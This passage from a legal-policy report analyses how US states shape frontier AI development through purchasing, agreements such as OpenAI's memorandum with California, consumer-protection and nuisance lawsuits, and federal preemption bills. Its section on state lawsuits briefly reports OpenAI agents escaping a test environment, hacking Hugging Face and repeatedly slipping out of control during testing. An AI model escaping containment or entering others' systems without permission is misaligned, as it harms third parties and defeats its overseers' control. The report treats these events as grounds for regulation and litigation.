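The exemption does not apply when a state uses its purchases to regulate. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the ban. Wisconsin was punishing companies for their labour records, regardless of what it was buying from them, and Congress had left such punishment to a federal agency.

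The Ninth Circuit distinguishes these situations by asking whether the state is trying to buy goods and services efficiently, as a private company would, and whether the requirement is too narrow to be an attempt to set general policy. In *Johnson v. Rancho Santiago Community College District* (2010), it held that a yes to either question is enough to protect the state.

The doctrine would matter most if Congress barred states from regulating the development of frontier models. California might then try three purchasing rules:

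- **A test for the product it buys.** California requires a chatbot for its benefits offices to pass an independent test for leaks of personal data. This is ordinary purchasing, and *Boston Harbor* should protect it.
- **A condition on everything the company sells.** California buys only from developers that put a shutdown mechanism in all their models, including those sold to private customers. The rule goes well beyond the state's own needs, so a court would probably treat it as regulation.
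- **A ban on repeat offenders.** California refuses to buy from any developer that has broken a federal AI law three times. *Gould* would be almost directly on point.

Congress could still override the doctrine in clear terms. The President apparently does not want it to, since Executive Order 14365 exempts state purchasing of AI from his legislative recommendation. The First Amendment also still applies. A state may decide what its own chatbot should say, but it would have a much weaker legal case for refusing to buy from a company because of opinions the company expressed elsewhere.

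### The Clean Truck Partnership

The closest precedent for a state agreement with a whole industry comes from vehicle pollution. The federal Clean Air Act forbids states to adopt or "attempt to enforce" emissions standards for new vehicles, but California can get a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Between 2021 and 2023, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted strict rules for heavy trucks. The truck makers' association sued in 2022, arguing that CARB had not given manufacturers the four years' lead time the act required.

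CARB wanted to avoid years of litigation, and the companies wanted more time and rules closer to the federal ones. They negotiated for nine months, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025) recounts, and signed the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023. The truck makers made three important promises:

- They would meet the listed California rules even if a court struck down the waivers or found that CARB had no authority to make the rules.
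- From model year 2036 they would sell only zero-emission trucks in California, a requirement for which the state had no waiver.
- They would not challenge the rules or waivers in court, or support anyone who did.

In return, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) promised changes that the industry had asked for, such as easier transitional limits. Its *Clean Truck Partnership Commitments* lists many of these promises as completed, so the companies had already benefited by the time they tried to leave the agreement.

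In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked the waivers for three of California's programmes. CARB still expected the companies to keep their promises. On 7 August the Justice Department told Daimler, Volvo and International to stop complying with what it called an illegal deal, according to Transport Topics. Four days later those three and Paccar sued CARB, its executive officer and Governor Newsom, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. They argued that federal law preempted both the rules and the agreement. The federal government then joined the case on their side.

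The same month, the FTC closed an antitrust investigation of the Partnership after the truck makers disavowed it. California told the court that the companies were trying to renege on their commitments, according to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*.

CARB then made its position worse by suing the companies in state court in late October for breach of contract. It asked for specific performance, an order to do what they had promised. On 31 October Judge Dena Coggins temporarily barred CARB from enforcing the Partnership. Bloomberg Law's *California Blocked From Enforcing Clean Truck Emissions Deal* (2025) reported that she found "serious questions" about whether federal law preempted it, and concrete, irreparable harm from the state lawsuit. Inside EPA's *Court Grants Industry Bid To Block CARB Enforcement Of Clean Truck Pact* (2025) describes the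 ruling as accepting the industry's view that CARB was using the contract as an indirect way to enforce rules that had lost their waivers.

But Coggins refused to suspend the underlying emissions rules because the companies had not shown that the rules would cause them irreparable harm, and she found that their First Amendment claim did not justify an injunction, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Her ruling on the Partnership was provisional. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction without finding that the challenger will probably win, as long as the claim raises serious questions and the balance of hardship strongly favours the challenger.

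California had already asked Coggins to dismiss the claims by the companies and the federal government. It is unclear whether she or an appeals court has since made a final ruling on the agreement.

### When an agreement works like a regulation

The Partnership was vulnerable mainly because the Clean Air Act forbids even an attempt to enforce a state emissions standard. CARB wrote its general rules into a contract and then asked a court to make companies obey them. It was not buying trucks, so it could not easily invoke the market participant doctrine. The companies' promise to follow the rules even if CARB lacked authority weakened its position further, because it showed that the contract was meant to replace the authority CARB might lose.

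In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted two requirements in the city port's agreements with trucking companies, one on parking and one on displaying a sign. A terminal operator that let in a truck without such an agreement committed a crime. The requirements were preempted despite being contract terms, because the port was using criminal penalties that no ordinary business could threaten.

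OpenAI's memorandum shares some features with the truck agreement, but the important ones are different.

| Feature | Clean Truck Partnership | OpenAI memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law that expressly bars state standards on the subject | Yes | No |
| Source of the state's leverage | Control over emissions rules and vehicle approvals | Supervision of a charity |
| Companies covered | Most large truck makers | One |
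| Terms that copy general state rules | Yes | No |
| Promise not to challenge the state in court | Yes | No |
| Lawsuit by the state to compel performance | Yes | None known |

The memorandum should therefore survive much more easily. The attorney general had to decide whether the restructuring would harm a charity whose mission concerns the safety of AI, and asking the charity to keep control of safety decisions is closely related to that task. Even a federal statute that barred states from regulating AI development might not affect the memorandum, because charity law applies to hospitals and museums too. The result would depend on the statute's wording. Because the memorandum is a contract, it would more easily fall outside a ban on state "laws and regulations" than a ban on any attempt to enforce a standard.

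Two terms are harder to connect to the supervision of a charity. OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its mission and its directors' legal duties, and must give notice before moving. If a California statute forced a company to stay, the company would have a strong dormant Commerce Clause claim. OpenAI agreed to the term, and the exceptions leave it considerable room to move, but a critic could fairly question whether the location of its headquarters has anything to do with protecting charitable assets.

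The memorandum also commits OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers. This commitment comes closer to regulating a product, but it is so vague that the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. A detailed list of features that ChatGPT must have would be easier to enforce, but it would look more like a regulation for one company.

How the attorney general enforces the agreement could matter as much as its text. Suing to keep the safety committee independent would fit his role. But if he threatened to reopen the restructuring unless OpenAI withheld a model he personally considered dangerous, OpenAI could argue that he was using a charity agreement to claim a power over releases that the legislature never gave him.

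### Whether governments should rely on agreements

Agreements can cover details that would be out of place in a statute. California's memorandum names the safety committee's first chair and specifies which board meetings he may attend. A legislature could hardly write such terms for every developer, because companies are structured differently. An agreement also gives a company the chance, before a proposed safeguard becomes a duty, to point out that it will not work.

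Speed is a weaker argument for agreements than it may seem. The companies in the Joint Commitment set their first deadlines about two months after signing, but their promises are not legally enforceable. The truck agreement took nine months to negotiate, and Delaware's review of OpenAI lasted more than a year, though both might have taken longer if the parties had fought over the same terms in court.

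Consent should make a lawsuit less likely, because companies rarely challenge terms they wanted. But this depends on circumstances. In the truck case, companies that had accepted the terms found it useful to argue that those terms were unlawful once the federal government changed sides. A company that expects a friendlier government may also sign an agreement now and plan to contest it later.

Developers also do not always consent freely. OpenAI needed to agree on its structure with two states that could have sued to block it. The pressure was legitimate because the states had a duty to protect the charity, but it still gave them influence over matters beyond charitable assets. The federal government can even use its purchasing power to push developers to weaken their safeguards. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen limits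 on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware.

Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. A rulemaking would have shown the public what CAISI wanted and how developers responded, but its agreements show neither. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. That risk doesn't justify hiding whether a developer must submit every model or what happens if it refuses. California did better by publishing its whole memorandum with OpenAI, although the public had no formal chance to comment on the draft.

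Agreements also treat competitors unequally. Bonta could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. He has no similar bargaining power over Google or Meta, which are ordinary corporations, so either can release a model that OpenAI's committee would have stopped. Companies that sign early may also shape terms that suit them and later burden smaller competitors. Offering every developer the same published terms would reduce that risk, but only a statute can bind companies that refuse to sign.

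## State lawsuits that seek to change how models are developed

Even without an AI statute or a developer's consent, a state can sue the developer under laws that apply to every business and ask a judge to order changes. By mid-November 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI in this way, and four nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other developers.

### The general laws behind the suits

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. California's version covers anything that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it or clean it up. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to help pay to remove the paint from houses built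 before 1951. Other states read the doctrine more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The word "unlawful" lets the state rely on a violation of almost any other law, while "unfair" can cover conduct that no other law forbids. Most states have similar consumer protection statutes. Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $2,500 for each violation in California.

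Deception, nuisance and unfairness claims support different kinds of court order. A company that falsely tells the public its testing is secure can stop the deception by correcting the statement. A deception claim is therefore a better basis for controlling what a developer says than how it trains a model. Nuisance and unfairness claims concern the developer's conduct itself, so they are a more direct way to change it.

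### What the plaintiffs want judges to order

| Suit | Court | Main claims | Order sought on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026; motion of 28 September | Circuit court, Highlands County | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states, 14 October | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
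| Four nonprofits, 12 November | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition | No model more capable than each company's current best |
| California, 16 November | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Monitoring systems and secure test environments |

**California's suit** is the most closely tied to harm that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring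 systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

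**Florida's suit** began as a case about ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. The orders requested in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) do not mention new models. Attorney General James Uthmeier added a request about them in September, when he asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing models without outside approval. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without notice, misrepresenting the product's safety, claiming it has human attributes and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

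Florida Attorney General Uthmeier relies heavily on OpenAI's warnings. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes his brief, which describes an injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". But a company can support rules for its whole industry without conceding that a judge should restrict it alone. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that it favoured policies covering every developer.

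OpenAI can object that Florida's motion goes beyond its complaint. In *De Beers v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge could not use a temporary order to deal with a matter outside the lawsuit, though Florida's courts do not have to follow that rule. Uthmeier can answer that the complaint accuses OpenAI of inadequate safety testing and asks the court to stop all the practices that broke the law. He could also amend the complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* found from court records that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

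The eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of their attorneys general are Republicans. In August, fifteen states had asked OpenAI, in a letter announced by the Iowa Attorney General, to stop tests like the one in July until it could show that it could run them safely. The October suits are mainly about the chatbot. Their central allegation, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the limit on self-improving models is one of many demands, which also include changes to the product, penalties and damages. In a reply quoted in Common Dreams' *State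 AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each defendant's best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

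Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation had suffered this kind of loss when it spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The groups therefore have a reasonable chance of getting their case heard, but that would not entitle them to a freeze on new models.

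A California law bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the developer's practices were unlawful or unfair and that those practices caused the harm.

No court is known to have ruled on whether any of these developers broke the law.

### Whether a judge can set conditions on training

An injunction should fit the violation the plaintiff proves and be clear enough for the defendant to obey. California's request does well on both counts. If OpenAI's test environments were insecure, ordering the company to secure them is an ordinary remedy, although the judge would need to specify what "secure" means.

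Florida wants an independent body to approve every new model, which would be close to a licensing requirement. Press accounts of its motion do not identify the body or the standard it would apply. The eight states' condition would be even harder to administer, because researchers have no agreed way to show that a self-improving model is aligned with human values. The freeze the nonprofits want would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. A judge would also have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" if it is better at programming but worse at medical advice.

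Possible future disasters are a weaker basis for an injunction than past intrusions. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeals court held that neighbours could not bring a private nuisance claim over fear that an airport's fuel tanks would explode. Public nuisance law gives the state more room to act before harm occurs, but a judge would still want evidence that the harm was likely. Bonta can point to break-ins, whereas the nonprofits' argument for a complete freeze depends much more on forecasts of catastrophe.

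Developers can also argue that judges are the wrong people to make these choices. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a federal court to treat power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a nuisance and cap them. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could gather scientific evidence and set general rules. OpenAI made a broader argument in an earlier suit by a Hawaii resident, saying that AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the President, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument is too broad to answer claims of deception or unsafe testing, which courts routinely decide in other industries. *American Electric Power* also helps developers less while no federal agency has authority over frontier training.

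A California judge could appoint technical experts to check whether OpenAI's test environments met the terms of an order. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a similar committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. This approach would work much better for a defined security problem than for a general decision about which models the world should have.

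#### How far one state's order can reach

A court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state, but that does not mean the state's law may govern everything the company does there. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose new car had been repainted without his knowledge. BMW had a national policy of not disclosing minor repairs, which was lawful in many states. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but could not punish BMW to change its lawful conduct in other states.

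OpenAI could use that reasoning against Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the injunction provision Florida cites makes orders "effective throughout the state", and doubts that it applies outside Florida. The state could instead ask the court to bar OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an independent party has tested it. That order would protect the people the state is responsible for without restricting training elsewhere.

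California has a better claim than other states to regulate how OpenAI develops its models because the company is based there. If engineers in San Francisco run an insecure test, the state is addressing conduct within its borders, even if the result affects customers elsewhere. A California order to stop training in another state would again raise the extraterritoriality problem.

The parties could also settle before a judge rules on these questions. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. No legislature had enacted those terms as a national code. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly change how it develops models, because the company would have agreed to apply the terms everywhere.

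### How federal law can displace tort duties

The threat of negligence damages can regulate a company almost as effectively as a statute, so federal law can also preempt duties that come from court decisions. The Supreme Court applied this idea to cigarettes in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about a smoker's lung cancer. A 1969 federal statute barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. The Court held that this blocked claims that the advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied or broken express promises. It also held that an older version of the statute, which barred only state-required "statements", did not preempt damages claims at all.

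Federal law can also displace a tort duty that no preemption clause covers, as it did in *Geier*, the airbag case. The Court limited that ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules let carmakers choose between two kinds of seat belt for some rear seats, but the Court held that preserving that choice was not an important federal aim, so a family could sue over the weaker belt.

*Wyeth v. Levine*, the case about the anti-nausea drug, shows why federal approval alone may not be enough to block a state lawsuit. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both its federally approved label and a state duty to give a stronger warning. The Court disagreed because federal rules let the company strengthen the label without waiting for permission. Makers of generic drugs could not do this, so the Court ruled for them in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011).

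*Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Roundup case, goes further because it rests on an express preemption clause. The central issue, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026), was whether the EPA's approval of one product's label creates a federal "requirement", and the Court held that it does. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) reports that Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch dissented. The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods whose federal statutes have similar clauses.

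Frontier developers have no equivalent protection now, since no federal agency approves their models for release. *Durnell* would matter if Congress had an agency approve a developer's safety documents and barred states from requiring anything different.

#### The climate case

*Suncor v. Boulder County* is closer to the AI suits because it concerns a national activity that harms people in many places. Local governments in Colorado sued oil companies for damages over climate change. The National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term* (2026) explains that the companies told the Supreme Court that the Constitution does not let one state's law resolve an interstate dispute, and that the Clean Air Act also bars such claims. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Boulder and Exxon's coming Supreme Court clash explained* reports that Colorado's highest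 court had let the case proceed because it sought compensation and not a limit on emissions.

According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Supreme Court scheduled the argument for 5 October 2026, and Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part. It is unclear whether the Court has ruled since. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* said before the argument that a decision was expected by mid-2027. The eight remaining Justices could divide evenly, which would leave the Colorado decision in place without setting a national precedent. They could also decide that the Court lacks jurisdiction. Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists jurisdiction as the second question in the case.

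A win for Boulder would help states that want damages from developers, but would do less for states that want courts to control training. Colorado's court stressed that Boulder was not asking it to regulate emissions, while Florida is asking a judge to restrict development. If the oil companies won under the Clean Air Act, the ruling would have little effect on AI, which has no comparable federal statute. If the Court instead held that the Constitution bars one state's law from governing an interstate harm, developers would have a strong new defence.

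A pollution case suggests how the Supreme Court might divide authority among states. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont residents sued over waste from a mill on the New York side of Lake Champlain. The Court held that the Clean Water Act barred claims under Vermont's nuisance law but allowed them under New York's, because the pollution came from New York. A similar rule for AI would favour California's law over Florida's in disputes about how OpenAI works in San Francisco. Such a rule would require a federal statute or a new constitutional ruling.

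### Present law and a possible federal standard

OpenAI is currently unlikely to defeat the development claims through ordinary preemption. No federal rule specifies how it must isolate an AI agent during a test, so a state duty to take reasonable care does not conflict with any federal standard.

The children's privacy claim in Florida is different because a federal statute covers that subject and bars inconsistent state liability. Uthmeier uses violations of the federal rules as evidence of an unfair practice under Florida law, and the permanent order he wants on children's data closely follows those rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal statute does not preempt state claims that match its requirements, and a Florida court could reach the same result.

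In California, OpenAI might argue that SB 53, the state's frontier law, protects it from a nuisance claim, because under the state's Civil Code something done under the express authority of a statute is not a nuisance. But SB 53 does not authorise insecure testing, so complying with it should not give the company immunity, though it could help show that the company was careful.

Congress could set a federal standard for containing AI agents and forbid states to enforce "a law or regulation" on how companies train or test frontier models, while preserving "generally applicable law". Bonta's deception claim should survive such a statute, since every business has a duty not to mislead customers. A claim for penalties over the July hack would also have a good chance. In *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Supreme Court read "a law or regulation" as excluding common-law duties, partly because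 Congress had also included a savings clause.

An order specifying how OpenAI must build its test environments would be much less secure. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general tried to use general consumer protection laws against misleading airline fare advertisements. A federal statute barred state rules relating to airline prices, but its savings clause preserved existing remedies. The Court held that the specific ban prevailed over the general savings clause. OpenAI could similarly argue that a detailed order about training is a frontier AI rule, even if it is based on a general nuisance statute.

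The federal standard's purpose would also matter. If Congress deliberately let developers choose among containment methods while researchers compared them, an order requiring one method would resemble the airbag duty in *Geier*. If the federal standard was only a minimum, the state could ask for stricter measures.

### The case for and against using general law

General law can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee. A nuisance or unfair competition claim can cover a serious hack that falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. The plaintiff can also obtain documents and question witnesses under oath. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its incidents. The evidence gathered this way could therefore be one of the suit's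 most useful effects, even if the state loses.

Attorneys general can also sue without waiting for a divided Congress to act. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Federal preemption clauses often exempt general state laws because Congress seldom wants to leave injured people without a remedy.

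But a nuisance statute does not specify how well a developer must isolate an agent, and a judge will decide only after something has gone wrong. Businesses face the same uncertainty under negligence law, but there they can often look to settled professional practice, and frontier testing has much less of it. The possible penalty is also hard to predict. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum under California's law would be $200,000 for each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted the people a company misled instead, and a million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

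Ten state suits also create a risk of incompatible orders. One judge might require OpenAI to keep conversations so that it can detect threats, while another might require it to delete data about minors promptly. OpenAI could satisfy two different security standards by following the stricter one, but it could not comply with both of these orders if they covered the same records.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. An injunction binds only the defendant and those acting with it, so if Florida won, Google could keep training models without the outside approval that OpenAI would need. The nonprofits' suit partly avoids this problem by naming five companies, but it omits other developers. A legislature can impose the same duty on all developers and tell them in advance what they must do.

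## Preemption clauses in bills before Congress

Congress could put the same duties on every frontier developer in the country and displace state laws on the same subjects, but by early December 2026 it had done neither. Members have circulated several proposals since 2025, which differ greatly in which state laws they would displace.

### What Congress may do to state law

Congress can override state law by regulating private parties, but it may not give orders to state governments, a limit known as the anti-commandeering rule. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. *Murphy*, the sports betting case, extended the rule to prohibitions,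 because forbidding a legislature to pass a law is also an order.

Many valid preemption clauses are also worded as orders to states. The statute that deregulated airlines, for instance, provides that no state may enforce a law related to airline prices. The Court explained in *Murphy* that such a clause is valid if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private parties. The airline clause meets this test because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices.

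A clause under which no state may "adopt or enforce" certain rules for AI developers should also be valid, especially if the same bill puts federal duties on those developers. New York's legislature could still pass a new frontier law, but developers would have a federal defence if the state tried to enforce it. Congress could not make California's attorney general enforce a federal AI standard. The two House texts discussed below avoid that problem by letting state attorneys general choose whether to take part in enforcement.

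A federal standard can be a ceiling, which displaces stricter state rules, or a floor, which displaces only weaker ones and leaves states free to add protections. A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. Most preemption bills contain savings clauses, which preserve particular kinds of state law.

### The moratorium of 2025

The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI or automated decision-making, but not laws meant to promote the technology. Those three verbs cover almost any rule about AI, including one against biased hiring software. The moratorium would have exempted general laws that apply to AI and everything else alike. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress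 Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws it blocked with essentially nothing.

Senators then tried to save the moratorium by narrowing it. One version would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued that almost any costly child safety rule failed that condition, so the exemption would have protected states much less than it seemed to. The Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

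In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered reviving preemption through the annual defence bill (Center for American Progress, 2025). A letter to congressional leaders opposed any return of a "sweeping moratorium" (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025), and the bill passed without a moratorium.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which they never introduced as a bill. Press accounts often confuse it with their later FRONTIER Act. For example, Keith reports that Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but the provision is in the June draft.

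The draft would have created federal duties much like those in the state frontier laws and barred states from "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. It would have exempted general laws, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bar on state laws would have ended after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired then too. Unless Congress acted before then, developers would have returned to state law with no federal replacement for the expired duties.

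The draft defined "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, fine-tuning the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Many laws about finished products also affect those steps. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a rule on how companies offer a chatbot to the public would probably survive preemption, but a rule that companies could meet only by training the model differently might not.

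Bullock expects judges to assess a law by its effect, whatever its drafters call it. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that this was a rule about sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because the ban in effect controlled which animals slaughterhouses could butcher. A state that banned the sale of models whose developers had skipped a certain test before release would face the same objection.

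On this reading, the draft would have preempted laws well beyond frontier safety. Bullock lists several that it would almost certainly displace, including California's training data law (AB 2013), Colorado's new AI statute and a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He adds that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so his prediction rests on cases about other wording. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which Congress used for airlines, and a court could read it more narrowly than he does.

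### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft because its preemption reached too far, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers three subjects:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, or of test results and other facts about a model that relate to that risk;
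- audits and other outside checks that relate to catastrophic risk, including any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model;
- reports to a government about safety or security incidents.

States could not adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The savings clauses preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, laws that protect minors, and states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

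The bill does not define "new", and courts could read it in at least three ways. A state could argue that an obligation is new only if the state adopts it after the federal act, which would save SB 53 and its counterparts. An obligation might also be new only if it goes beyond the federal duties, so that a matching state duty survives. The Supreme Court read a preemption clause this way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), when it allowed state claims that duplicated federal rules for medical devices. The sponsors plainly intend a third meaning that covers all three state frontier laws, because the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names those laws as the clause's targets. Their reading is probably the best one, since the three subjects closely match those laws and the bill bars states from enforcing requirements as well as adopting them. But a sponsor's summary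 is not part of the statute, and Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

#### Gaps between the ban and the federal duties

Section 9 would take effect when the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, California could stop receiving incident reports that day, but the Commerce Department would have until late August to set up a federal reporting channel. Developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and commission their first federal audits. Illinois's audit duty, which starts in January 2028, would never apply.

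The largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. That duty would begin a year after the department licensed the first such organization. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the market for verification will take years to build, while the preemption is immediate and has no sunset.

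A second gap concerns which companies the bill covers. Illinois requires audits from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require them from frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both counted over three years. The bill would not require a framework or audit from a company that earned $2 billion a year but had spent $700 million on AI development over three years, and it would bar states from requiring either. The Commerce Department could raise the spending threshold by regulation but not lower it, so this gap could grow.

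Two of the bill's three subjects concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which the bill does not define. If a state required companies that make diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients, a developer could argue that Section 9 bars the rule, even if its model is far too small for any federal duty to apply. Carson warns of this danger for patients and consumers. The state could answer that the subject's heading refers to frontier AI and that the listed examples are all serious failures, such as stolen weights.

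### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

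The test for "more protective" will be the hardest part to draft. Developers and states could disagree about whether to compare whole laws, single provisions or the effect on a particular company. They could also disagree about what protects people. For example, requiring developers to publish detailed results of bioweapons tests would inform the public better than requiring a summary, but it might also help someone build a weapon.

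In other fields, Congress has set up ways to decide whether a state law is more protective than federal law. Federal medical privacy rules let "more stringent" state laws stand, and the Department of Health and Human Services has defined that phrase by regulation. For financial privacy, Congress lets state laws stand if they give people greater protection, and a federal agency decides whether they do. An agency can decide faster and more consistently than many separate courts. But if the decision belonged to a Commerce Department that opposed state AI laws, the department could reject most stricter state laws, and the federal minimum would then operate almost as a maximum.

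### Proposals without a settled text

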